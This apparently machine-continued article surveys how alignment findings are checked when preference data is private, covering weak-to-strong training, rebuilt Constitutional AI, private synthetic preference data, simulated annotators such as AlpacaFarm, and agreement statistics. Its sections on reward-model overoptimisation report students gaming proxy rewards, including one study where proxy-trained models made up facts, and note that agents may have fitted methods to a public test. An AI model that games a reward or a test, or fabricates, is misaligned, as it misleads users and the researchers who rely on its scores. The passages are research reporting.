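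Switching between two public datasets therefore does over four times as much damage as replacing human labels with a weak model's, the effect under study. HelpSteer3's preferred answers average 389 tokens (word fragments) against 56 for Anthropic Helpful, and its prompts are more than three times as long. The annotators and their instructions also differ, and because all of these vary together, the experiment cannot show which one matters. ChatGPT's comparisons may well differ from any public set as much as the public sets differ from each other.

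Le and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its internal representations of the answers drift from those of a frozen copy. This reduces the average number of points lost to weak labels from 1.15 to 0.23. It cannot reduce the 5.22 points, which by definition do not depend on how the student handles weak labels.

Using a dataset of the same name doesn't guarantee a common test. Le and colleagues had 115,396 training pairs from Anthropic Helpful, while *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* has 34,873 because it leaves out samples longer than 512 tokens. The choice of models also affects results. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when the weak and strong models are close in size.

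### A team with both kinds of data

Anthropic's researchers could check a public result against private comparisons. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) used HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 for training, with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 23%. They then gave the problem to nine Claude agents, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared findings. After five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents reached 97%.

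The team tried one of the agents' methods, which had scored 78%, on Anthropic's own data. The method treats each weak label as a noisy estimate of the true label. The strong model makes a first guess at the true label by choosing between the two answers under several wordings and in both orders. The program estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example, combines these error rates with the first guess using Bayes' rule, and trains the student on the corrected labels.

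With Claude Sonnet 4 and a production dataset of helpfulness comparisons, the method gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The strong model's first guesses were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these guesses badly, because they had the model answer just "A" or "B" without reasoning first.

This was a single attempt with one method on a different model, so it doesn't prove that public results generally fail on private data. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions for scoring, and may have fitted their methods to the public test. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any method developed entirely on public comparisons, including those in HelpSteer3.

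### Rebuilding Constitutional AI from its description

Constitutional AI's data are easier to rebuild than most alignment datasets because a model produced the harmlessness labels. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) did so in *Beyond Preferences* to compare two constitutions, or lists of principles. They had derived one only from people's choices between answers in HelpSteer2, and the other from the reasons people gave for those choices and from PRISM survey statements about how AI should behave.

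The researchers began with 2,000 prompts from ALERT, a public collection designed to provoke unsafe answers. Following Anthropic's method, they had an instruction-tuned Mistral model revise its own answers using randomly drawn principles. They then used the revised answers as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

For the preference pairs, the resulting model answered each of 4,000 ALERT prompts twice, at different levels of randomness (temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9). GPT-4.1-mini then picked the answer that better fitted a randomly drawn principle. It did not pick one in 24 cases for one constitution and 26 for the other, leaving 3,976 and 3,974 pairs.

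Bell and colleagues kept the order of steps and the random draw of principles, but made substantial changes. They used new prompts, principles and models, and replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. They also recorded a single choice for each pair, whereas Anthropic had used the judge's probabilities, so an uncertain verdict counts as much as a confident one. Their preference data covers only the red-teaming prompts and has no counterpart to Anthropic's human comparisons for helpfulness.

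Bell and colleagues compared the two finished models on 100 more ALERT prompts and labelled the themes in each answer themselves. The model trained on the constitution inferred from choices alone made harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of its answers, compared with 11% for the other model. Their scores on a general knowledge test were almost the same, 62.1% and 62.4%. The difference in harmfulness makes sense because the principles inferred from choices were mostly about style, such as using clear paragraphs.

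Both models went through the same rebuilt procedure, so the comparison is good evidence that the choice of constitution matters within that procedure, but weak evidence about Anthropic's original finding that such training makes a model less harmful without making it evasive. The 11% figure also does not measure the constitution's effect alone, because the instructions for rewriting answers required the model to refuse unsafe requests whichever principle it had drawn.

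### Character training, with less to go on

Character training shapes a chatbot's personality and apparent values. Companies have described it only in outline, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) had to invent many of the details in *Open Character Training*. They kept the idea of a written constitution but phrased theirs in the first person, with about ten statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". They did this for 11 personas, including a humorous, a loving and a deliberately malicious one.

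GLM 4.5 Air, a larger open model, received the constitution and answered each prompt in character. The student answered the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trained the student to prefer the larger model's answer. As in delta learning, the label records which model wrote the answer, and the student may pick up other GLM habits along with the intended character.

In the next stage, the student wrote about its own character and held conversations with itself. Maiya and colleagues used 12,000 of these texts for supervised fine-tuning, so that the student would fill in details the constitution had left out.

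To test the result, the researchers gave each model two traits and told it to adopt one without revealing which. GLM 4.5 Air then guessed the choice from the model's answer. Repeating this 25,000 times produced a ranking of about 150 traits. The average correlation between the rankings of three student models rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so the same constitution had pushed different models towards a similar character.

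The open attempt at character training shows that an open recipe can work. It doesn't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's recipe has the same effect, because neither company has published a dataset or figure to compare it with. Bell and colleagues could at least follow a detailed method, whereas the researchers working on character training had to invent some of the steps. If their attempt had failed, they would have learned almost nothing about the companies' methods, because any of the invented steps could have caused the failure.

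### Publishing a private version of the labels

An organisation that withholds preference data for privacy reasons can train a model on the real comparisons and publish synthetic pairs instead. Researchers working only from a description of the dataset can't do this because they don't have the comparisons. The synthetic pairs might still reproduce someone's prompt or reveal how a particular annotator voted.

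Differential privacy puts a limit on this. Let A be a program with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, nobody can learn much about a single record from the output, because the output would have been almost as likely without that record. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Apart from the small allowance δ, the probabilities with and without the record can differ by a factor of up to 1.6 at ε = 0.5, 7.4 at ε = 2, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8.

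*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, May 2026) introduced DPPrefSyn, a three-step method.

1. **Group the comparisons.** A public embedding model turns each prompt and answer into a list of 1,024 numbers. The program subtracts the rejected answer's list from the chosen one's, which gives a direction representing what the annotator preferred. It compresses each direction to 20 numbers and sorts the comparisons into five clusters, so that people with similar tastes tend to end up together. It adds noise in both operations.

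2. **Learn a reward model for each cluster.** The score is a weighted sum, r = θ · z, where z represents the prompt and answer and θ holds the cluster's weights. Training minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss. At each step, the program limits how far any one comparison can move the weights, then adds random noise.

3. **Make new pairs from public prompts.** LLaMA-7B-chat writes five answers to each prompt. The program picks a cluster at random, in proportion to its size, and scores the answers with that cluster's reward model. The highest and lowest become the chosen and rejected answers, unless their scores are within 0.5 of each other.

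The first step uses a quarter of the privacy budget ε and the second uses the rest. The third uses none, because further processing of a differentially private result cannot weaken the guarantee. Anyone can therefore train any number of models on the published pairs.

The differential privacy guarantee protects each comparison separately. An annotator who contributed 100 comparisons has much weaker protection, because in the worst case the values of ε add up. Gao and Yang also set δ to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. This is rather lenient, because a program that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with that δ and an ε of zero.

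### Results against the real labels

Gao and Yang treated three public datasets as if they were private and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with SFT followed by DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred Pythia's answer to the one people had chosen. "No noise" means training without privacy protection.

| Dataset | Before training | Real, no noise | Real, ε = 2 | Synthetic, ε = 0.5 | Synthetic, ε = 2 | Synthetic, no noise |
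|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 2.1% | 8.2% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 11.0% | 12.4% |
| Anthropic HH | 12.1% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 55.1% | 56.5% | 57.5% |
| OpenAI TL;DR | 11.6% | 64.5% | 62.0% | 67.5% | 68.5% | 72.2% |

The synthetic pairs beat the real ones on every dataset, even when the synthetic pairs had the strictest privacy level and the real data had no noise. They also protected against a practical attack for detecting whether a given comparison was in the training data. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the attack scored 70 against a Qwen model trained on real OpenAssistant data at ε = 4 and 51 against the same model trained on synthetic pairs.

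A synthetic dataset can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels behind it, so the advantage must come from elsewhere. On Anthropic HH at ε = 2, SFT on the chosen answers alone took the student to 55.2%, and DPO added only 1.3 points. Nearly all the improvement came from imitating LLaMA-7B-chat, which writes better answers than the models of 2022. LLaMA-7B-chat appears to be the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. If so, much of the synthetic data's success depends on another private dataset, the human comparisons Meta used to train that model.

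Gao and Yang tested whether better prompts or a better generator explained DPPrefSyn's lead over the method that uses real data. On OpenAssistant at ε = 4, DPPrefSyn scored 11.9% and the real-data method scored 6.1%. When they gave the real-data method answers from DPPrefSyn's generator, its score rose to 9.5%. When they gave DPPrefSyn the OpenAssistant prompts, its score fell to 10.4%. They conclude that neither the prompts nor the generator fully explains the lead. If the real-data method also used OpenAssistant's prompts when its score rose, as seems likely, DPPrefSyn leads by 0.9 points when both methods use the same prompts and generator.

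Changing the generator has a much larger effect. These results are for OpenAssistant, with synthetic pairs at ε = 4:

| Student | Real, no noise | Synthetic, Qwen3-4B generator | Synthetic, Llama-3-8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4% | 86.5% | 51.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 33.9% | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.1% | 60.3% | 42.3% |

Two of the three students do better when trained on synthetic data than on real data, but clearly worse when the Llama generator produces the synthetic data. Removing all the privacy noise improves the synthetic results by less than two points, so noise is not what limits them.

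DPPrefSyn is a promising way to train a model without exposing anyone's data. It is less suitable for repeating a published experiment because the prompts are different. For the summarisation task, they are BBC news articles instead of Reddit posts. Keeping only the best and worst of five answers also removes many pairs that are close in quality.

Differential privacy doesn't solve the problem of commercial secrecy. It hides individual records but preserves the overall pattern of preferences, which a company would want to keep from its competitors.

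### What a success or a failure proves

How much a repeat should change anyone's mind depends on how likely its result was in either case:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(result if the finding is true) / P(result if it is false)

Suppose a researcher is 50% confident in a finding and tries to replicate it with a substitute dataset written by a capable chat model. The replication would succeed 90% of the time if the finding were true, but also 70% of the time if it were false, because the chat model already behaves the way the training is supposed to make the student model behave. A success would then raise the researcher's confidence only to 56%, while a failure would lower it to 25%.

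Suppose the substitute is a public dataset that differs a lot from the original. The repeat might succeed half the time if the finding were true and 5% of the time if it were false. A success raises confidence to 91%, but a failure lowers it only to 34%, because the poor match could easily explain it. These invented numbers illustrate that the two kinds of substitute have opposite weaknesses.

One of DPPrefSyn's published samples illustrates the problem with chat models. The prompt asks for help laundering money through virtual currency, and both the chosen and the rejected answer refuse. A student trained on this pair with SFT learns to refuse no matter which answer is labelled as chosen, so a drop in its harmfulness doesn't show whether preference labels can teach harmlessness. To find out how much the labels contribute, a researcher can train a second student on the same answers with the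 labels assigned at random. If it improves just as much, the improvement comes from the answers rather than the labels.

Weak-to-strong experiments have a similar weakness in the student model. Burns and colleagues used models with no alignment training, and still worried that human text in the pretraining data had made the task too easy. Le and colleagues' Llama student had already been instruction-tuned, so it may have been good at predicting human preferences before it was trained on any weak labels. That could account for some of its high PGR. Measuring how well the student predicts human choices before the experiment would help to separate the effect of the weak labels from that of earlier training.

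When a replication using synthetic data fails, the most useful check is to try the same method on a public dataset. A researcher could rebuild Anthropic's HH comparisons from the published description alone, run the experiment on both versions, and see whether the results match. If they don't, a failed replication that used the same recipe to replace withheld data is only weak evidence against the original finding. A match makes such a failure stronger evidence, though the withheld dataset may still have peculiarities that its description leaves out.

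The data holder can do better than any of this by running the outsiders' code on the original comparisons and publishing the accuracy figures, much as Anthropic did with its agents' method. Outsiders would have to trust the figures, but the holder could answer the question without releasing any comparisons.

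## Can a model replace human annotators when training methods are compared?

Simulated labels are good enough for comparing training methods if they rank the methods as human labels would. Some researchers leave people out of the experiment and treat one model's preferences as the truth. Others try to imitate human annotators, including their inconsistency, and then check the simulated ranking against a human one.

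### A reward model as the standard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a student can raise its reward-model score before its answers get worse. They defined an answer's true quality as its score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers set aside a tenth for testing and trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a student against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

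Fitting these curves with human comparisons would be far too expensive. A human win rate near 50% has a standard error of one percentage point after 2,500 comparisons. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per comparison, one point on one curve would cost $3,250, and the curves need many points. The gold model can score any answer at any stage of training for almost nothing, and it always gives the same answer the same score. When the proxy score rises and the gold score falls, the proxy must be wrong.

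The team optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the student itself. Best-of-n sampling leaves the student alone, draws n answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used the KL divergence, which is the average of log[p(answer) / p₀(answer)], the same ratio that appears in the RLHF penalty. With d as its square root and R as the gold score relative to the starting model, the curves that fitted best were:

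best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how fast quality improves at first, and β determines how soon the improvement runs out. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate the number of samples at which the gold score peaks. Suppose, with invented values, that α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score then peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, with a gain of 1.25. At 60,000 samples the gain is down to 1.16, although the proxy score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for the best-of-n gold score using data up to 1,000 samples, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000.

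Larger proxies and more data both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same data four times didn't help. Larger students gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

Even with a perfectly known standard, which method looks better depends on what is held equal. At equal KL divergence, best-of-n optimises more than reinforcement learning. At equal proxy score, the two look much more alike, and reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak.

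Gao and colleagues acknowledge the design's limitations. The gold model and its proxies share an architecture, so their errors may be correlated in a way that the errors of people and a reward model are not. The experiment also can't measure how far the labels depart from what people want, only how far a proxy departs from its labels.

### Newer versions of the design

Researchers still use this set-up, now often with a language model as the gold judge. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash relabel 89,625 comparisons from UltraFeedback. They replaced the existing GPT-4 labels because their experiment generates new answers as it runs, and they wanted the same model to label both old and new answers.

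Formenti and colleagues tested whether disagreement between reward models predicts errors. They trained five preference models on separate parts of the data and averaged the predictions. The average matched the gold label 92.0% of the time on the tenth of held-out comparisons where the five models disagreed least, and 59.4% of the time on the tenth where they disagreed most. Formenti and colleagues warn that the errors they count "should not be read as departures from human judgment".

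Studies using new gold standards still find overoptimisation. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used two gold reward models, which makes the result less dependent on the quirks of one. Between 41% and 66% of the students' gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. One proxy rewarded confident detail, and in at least 97% of tests, students trained on it made up facts about things that do not exist. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training score came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. The gold score on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score rose to 72%.

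In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used this design to compare four versions of RLHF on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They simulated annotators with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The standard version collects all its labels before training Gemma. The most elaborate version updates Gemma continually, draws 16 answers to each prompt, and requests a label for the pair on which 100 small networks disagree most. With 20,000 labels, it did as well as the standard version with more than 200,000. Extrapolating to a million labels, Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold reduction in the labels needed.

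The reward model that supplied the training labels also scored the finished students and produced all the reported win rates. The argument that the result will carry over to human annotators is that the simulator is much larger than the students, so its choices are complicated enough to resemble people's. That complexity makes the task hard, but not necessarily in the same way as human labels would. Human annotators disagree with one another, and a method that seeks out disputed pairs might use much of its labelling budget on questions of taste. A large saving with human labels seems plausible, but the tenfold saving was measured with the simulator.

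*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) makes a more modest claim for the same kind of experiment. It uses a judge to test ways of choosing which answers to pair, and presents this as a controlled comparison rather than a full replacement for human judgement.

### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

None of these studies shows whether people would rank the methods in the same order. Dubois and colleagues tested this directly with AlpacaFarm, the 2023 simulator from Stanford. They ranked the methods twice, once using models trained on simulated labels and judged by simulated annotators, and once using models trained on human labels and judged by people, then compared the two rankings.

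AlpacaFarm simulated a pool of 13 annotators using five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003, an earlier OpenAI model. The prompts differed in their examples and format, and two of the GPT-4 prompts included instructions to favour long or short answers. For training data, AlpacaFarm also replaced half the labels with random choices, which flips 25% of all labels on average. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, compared with $300 for labels from crowdworkers.

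Before the flips, a simulated annotator agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, and a fourth person did so on 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so neither figure is high, but by this measure the simulated annotators were about as good as human ones.

Every method started from LLaMA 7B fine-tuned with SFT on 10,000 examples. That model wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and both human and model annotators labelled the pairs. The human labels came from 16 crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. The table shows win rates against Davinci003 on 805 test instructions. PPO is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and expert iteration is SFT on answers picked by best-of-n.

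| Method | Simulated labels, simulated judges | Human labels, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (not trained by the team) | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples (the starting point) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further SFT on the preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

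### How well the rankings matched

The rank correlation between the two columns was 0.98 with GPT-4 and other outside models included, where 1 means identical order. Some of that comes from easy cases, such as GPT-4 beating a LLaMA model with no fine-tuning. For the six methods the team trained, the correlation was 0.94, which is what swapping one pair of neighbours in a ranking of six gives, since 1 − (6 × 2)/(6 × 35) = 0.94.

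The two SFT models are next to each other in both rankings, but in opposite order. People ranked the model trained on 10,000 examples higher, while the simulated judges ranked the one trained on 52,000 higher. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so neither gap is reliable and the reversal may be due to chance.

The other reversal is between PPO and ChatGPT. Human annotators put PPO 2.2 points ahead, whereas simulated annotators put ChatGPT 14.6 points ahead. Dubois and colleagues count neither reversal as a major mistake, because nobody would expect a 7-billion-parameter model to beat ChatGPT by much. But a gap of almost 17 points is too large to be sampling noise. The two PPO models were trained on different labels, which may account for some of it. It may also matter that four of the 13 simulated annotators ran on ChatGPT, since the team found that simulated annotators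 favour answers from their own model.

The simulation reproduced the ranking of the methods better than the sizes of the gaps between them. PPO improved on its starting point by 10.1 points in simulation and 10.8 with human annotators. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation but only 1.4 with human annotators. Further SFT on the preferred answers made no difference in simulation but lowered the score by 6.4 points with human annotators. The simulation ranked expert iteration correctly but overstated its gain, which would have misled someone deciding whether the method was worth the computing time.

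DPO tied with PPO in simulation, at 46.8%, but the team did not train DPO on human labels. The validation therefore provides no direct evidence about DPO, which much later work on synthetic preferences relies on.

### Why the simulator needed errors

Dubois and colleagues found that a single GPT-4 annotator, with its randomness turned off, gave misleading results about training. A single GPT-4 prompt looks like the better choice when judged by agreement, since the best one matched the human majority 68% of the time, more often than the pool did and slightly more often than a person did.

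With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as the student's reward-model score increased. The noisy pool produced the same pattern, but with the single GPT-4 annotator, win rates kept rising. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of a possible 390 steps on human labels, so a researcher who relied on GPT-4 would have trained for much too long. With the GPT-4 annotator, best-of-1024 also came out well ahead of PPO, the opposite of the result with human labels.

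The likely reason is that GPT-4 was too consistent. A single human annotation differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with about 10% for GPT-4. A reward model can learn a consistent annotator's preferences quite accurately from 10,000 pairs, which leaves few errors for the student to exploit. Using 13 annotators raised the disagreement rate to 26%, and adding the flips raised it to 43%, somewhat above the human level.

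Flipping labels had the largest effect. Without it, there was no decline as best-of-n drew more samples, even with the pool of 13 annotators. A decline did appear with a single GPT-4 annotator and flipped labels, but it was strongest when the flips were combined with the full pool.

If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, an answer that a share p of annotators would prefer wins 0.25 + 0.5p of the labels. An answer preferred by 60% of annotators, for example, wins only 55% of the labels. The ranking is unchanged, but the margin over 50% is halved, so measuring it equally well takes roughly four times as many labels. On close pairs, 10,000 labels with this flip rate therefore give about as much information as 2,500 clean ones.

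This helps to reconcile AlpacaFarm with Gao and colleagues, who found plenty of overoptimisation even though their gold model's labels were always consistent. Their proxies were smaller than the gold model, often by a factor of hundreds, and some had little data. AlpacaFarm's reward model, by contrast, had 7 billion parameters and an annotator that was easy to imitate. Overoptimisation can happen without noise, and anything that makes the reward model worse, including noisy labels, will bring the peak closer.

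Dubois and colleagues tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, and chose 25% as the noise rate because it was the lowest that produced overoptimisation. The simulator reproduces the human curve partly because the noise rate was chosen this way, so the match between the rankings is better evidence for the simulator.

Uniform flips are also unlike human error. People mix up answers that are close in quality but seldom prefer gibberish to a good reply, whereas the program flips the labels on both kinds of pair equally often. Asghari and colleagues model errors more realistically by drawing each label from the Bradley–Terry probability, so a score difference of 1.1 produces the "wrong" label 25% of the time and a difference of 3 only 5% of the time.

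### A faithful simulator is a poor teacher

The noise that made AlpacaFarm realistic also made its labels worse for training. Dubois and colleagues had people judge PPO models trained on each kind of label:

| Labels used for PPO | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| None (the SFT starting point) | 44% |
| Noisy pool of 13 simulated annotators | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| Human annotators | 55% |

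They describe this as a trade-off. A simulator that reproduces overoptimisation is useful for choosing a method, which the researcher then applies to human labels. A single consistent annotator is better for training a model to release.

The simulated judges had put PPO ten points above its starting point, but people gave the best PPO model from the simulator a win rate of 43%, which was no improvement. PPO did improve the model in people's judgment, but only after retraining on human labels. A win rate from such a simulator is therefore not an estimate of how much people will like the model.

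Noise can't fully explain the poor result either, because the human labels were nearly as inconsistent as the noisy pool's and still produced the best model. Perhaps human inconsistency does less harm because it occurs mostly on pairs of similar quality. The simulated annotators also had different preferences from the humans, which more votes would not fix. When the team compared majority votes of four, the simulated and human majorities disagreed on more than a third of pairs.

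Settings carried over from simulated to human labels less well than methods did. The best KL penalty strength for PPO was 0.002 with simulated labels and 0.02 with human ones. A researcher who moves from a simulator to human data should expect to retune the settings.

### Other models and other people

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their test covered simple, single-turn instructions, one 7-billion-parameter base model and a small group of crowdworkers who liked long answers. It also relied on annotator models much stronger than the models being trained, and the developer of a leading model would not have such annotators.

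Using a single base model may be the most serious of these limits. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes with the same code and data, then tested them on school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT scored 54.4%, DPO 49.1% and SimPO, a variant of DPO without the frozen reference model, 38.7%. At 7 billion parameters the order reversed, with SimPO at 85.8%, DPO at 83.9% and SFT at 76.4%.

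These scores measure correct answers, not preferences, and part of the reversal came from how well the models followed the required answer format. Li also used a less resource-intensive form of training for the largest model, though it made little difference where both forms were tried. Even so, if the ranking of methods can change with model size under a fixed standard, a simulator's success with one 7-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about models ten times larger.

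Li's results also suggest that many comparisons are harder than AlpacaFarm's. None of 19 DPO variants was significantly better than the original over five runs each. Human judges' scores for AlpacaFarm's methods spanned 17 points, and a simulator that can rank those methods may not help separate methods one point apart.

Few teams check their results with people after a full training run because doing so is expensive. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained models with RLHF and collected votes on them through a crowdsourcing platform. They used the votes to identify which inexpensive tests of a reward model best predict how much people will like the model trained with it. This question is narrower than AlpacaFarm's, but the answer is based on human judgement.

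*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) used a larger and more varied group of people. It brought back 530 participants from 52 countries who had contributed to the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. The models were an ordinary Llama model, one that received a description of the user in its prompt, one trained on everyone's PRISM preferences, and one that had also learned a profile of each participant. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant from their survey answers.

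Both versions of the experiment compared the same four models, so they test simulated judges but not simulated training labels. On average the simulated judges did very well. Estimates of the models' overall strengths from simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.99 when GPT-4o read the participants' conversations and 0.98 when it held conversations itself.

GPT-4o's individual judgements were poor by comparison. It picked the participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time from the real conversations and 32.3% from its own, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings matched their first choice 68.8% of the time. In its own conversations, GPT-4o also ranked the first model listed as best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2% of the time. People showed only a slight preference for the last position.

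Averages can be accurate despite this because Kirk and colleagues shuffled the models. Over 1,855 matched trials, the position bias affected all four models about equally, and many of the other errors cancelled out. It also helped that people and GPT-4o favoured longer answers to about the same degree, as the two fine-tuned models wrote the longest ones.

When GPT-4o judged the real conversations, it reversed the order of the top two models. People had rated the personalised model only 1.46 points out of 100 above the one trained on everyone's preferences, so the error is small in statistical terms. But one of the study's main questions was whether personal profiles add anything to pooled training, and the simulated judges' ratings led to the opposite answer from those of the people they were imitating.

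## How is synthetic data checked against human judgement?

Few projects can afford to rerun a whole experiment with people, as AlpacaFarm's team did, so most researchers compare the synthetic data with human data instead. The weakest checks compare surface statistics such as answer length. Comparing labels pair by pair is more informative, and measuring properties of the whole dataset also covers its prompts and answers. The strongest check is a transfer test, in which a researcher trains a reward model on either the synthetic or the human dataset and tests it on the other.

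### Surface statistics

Simple statistics such as length can quickly reveal a large mismatch between synthetic and human-labelled data. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) generated Chinese preference data from a list of 724 university subjects, using GPT-4 to write the prompts and label the answers. Their answers average 983 tokens, against 216 in Huozi-RLHF, a human-ranked Chinese dataset, and their prompts are more than five times as long. They were not trying to copy Huozi-RLHF, but differences this large would show that an attempted copy had failed.

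A match means much less than a mismatch. When DeepSeek-V2 wrote prompts from the same list of university subjects, the mix of disciplines came out almost the same as GPT-4's. This shows that the list controls the mix, but a chatbot's users may want quite different things from what a university teaches. Labels can also be wrong without affecting these numbers. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every pair would leave the prompts, topics and average answer length unchanged, but it would reverse the preferences a student model learns.

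### Agreement and chance

Some of the agreement between two annotators is pure luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often a judge and a person would match if each picked the first answer at their usual rate but ignored what the answers said. Suppose they agree on 84% of pairs. If both pick the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68. If both pick the first answer 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. In the second case, a program that always picked the first answer would agree with the person 80% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

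Such lopsided choices can arise when the better model's answer always comes first or when annotators favour one position. If the order is random and nobody favours a position, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (2 × agreement) − 1. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers then gives a kappa of 0.26, and the 77% between OpenAI's summary labellers and researchers gives 0.54.

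Krippendorff's alpha does the same job for any number of annotators, even when different people label different items:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average disagreement between pairs of labels on the same item, and expected disagreement is the average between pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset. Researchers can weight disagreements by size, so that "slightly better" against "much better" counts for less than "much better" against "much worse".

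In the two examples above, observed disagreement is 0.16 and expected disagreement is 0.50 or 0.32, so alpha equals kappa, apart from a small correction for sample size. The two measures differ when one annotator picks the first answer more often than the other. If a person picks it 50% of the time and a judge picks it 80% of the time, they can agree on at most 70% of pairs. At that maximum, kappa is 0.40 and alpha is 0.34. Alpha is lower because it also counts the difference in how often they pick the first answer as disagreement, which makes it slightly stricter on a judge with a position bias.

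### Why agreement between people is the yardstick

A judge that matches people 75% of the time may sound mediocre, but people often match each other less than that. Suppose most people would prefer one answer in each pair, and each annotator independently picks it with probability q. Two annotators then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If two annotators agree 63% of the time, then q, the probability that an annotator picks the answer most people prefer, is about 76%. A judge that always picked that answer would therefore match a single annotator only about 76% of the time, though this is still more often than annotators agree with each other.

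Jin and colleagues measured all the combinations. Three doctoral students and six models, including GPT-4, each labelled the same 300 pairs.

| Annotators compared | Lowest agreement | Average | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 76.7% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| A person and a model | 74.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Two models | 89.6% | 92.7% | 96.0% |

The agreement between people and models is good evidence that the models can label pairs like these about as well as these three students. The pairs may have been fairly easy, because the answers came from a pool of 65 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters. One student agreed with the models 78% of the time on average and another 87%, so a team with one annotator could have reported either figure.

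Agreement between models, which was above 90% for 13 of the 15 combinations, is much weaker evidence. A model with its randomness turned off always agrees with a copy of itself, whether or not it is right. The formula for q gives a rough idea of how much the models' errors overlap. The agreement figures imply that a student picked the majority's answer about 88% of the time and a model about 94%. If the models' errors were independent, two models would agree on about 88% of pairs, but they agreed on 93%. This suggests that the models depart from human preferences on many of the same pairs, so a second model's agreement adds little evidence.

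### The alternative annotator test

Agreement figures do not settle whether a model can take a person's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a procedure for deciding this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled. For preference pairs, it works like this:

1. Leave out one annotator, say Ana. For each pair, calculate the share of the other annotators who agree with Ana and the share who agree with the model.
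2. Give the model a point on each pair where its share is at least as high as Ana's. Give Ana a point where her share is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both get a point.
3. Subtract the model's point from Ana's on each pair, and call the average difference m. A paired t-test then checks whether m is clearly below an allowance ε, using t = (m − ε) / (s / √n), where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. If it is, the model wins against Ana.
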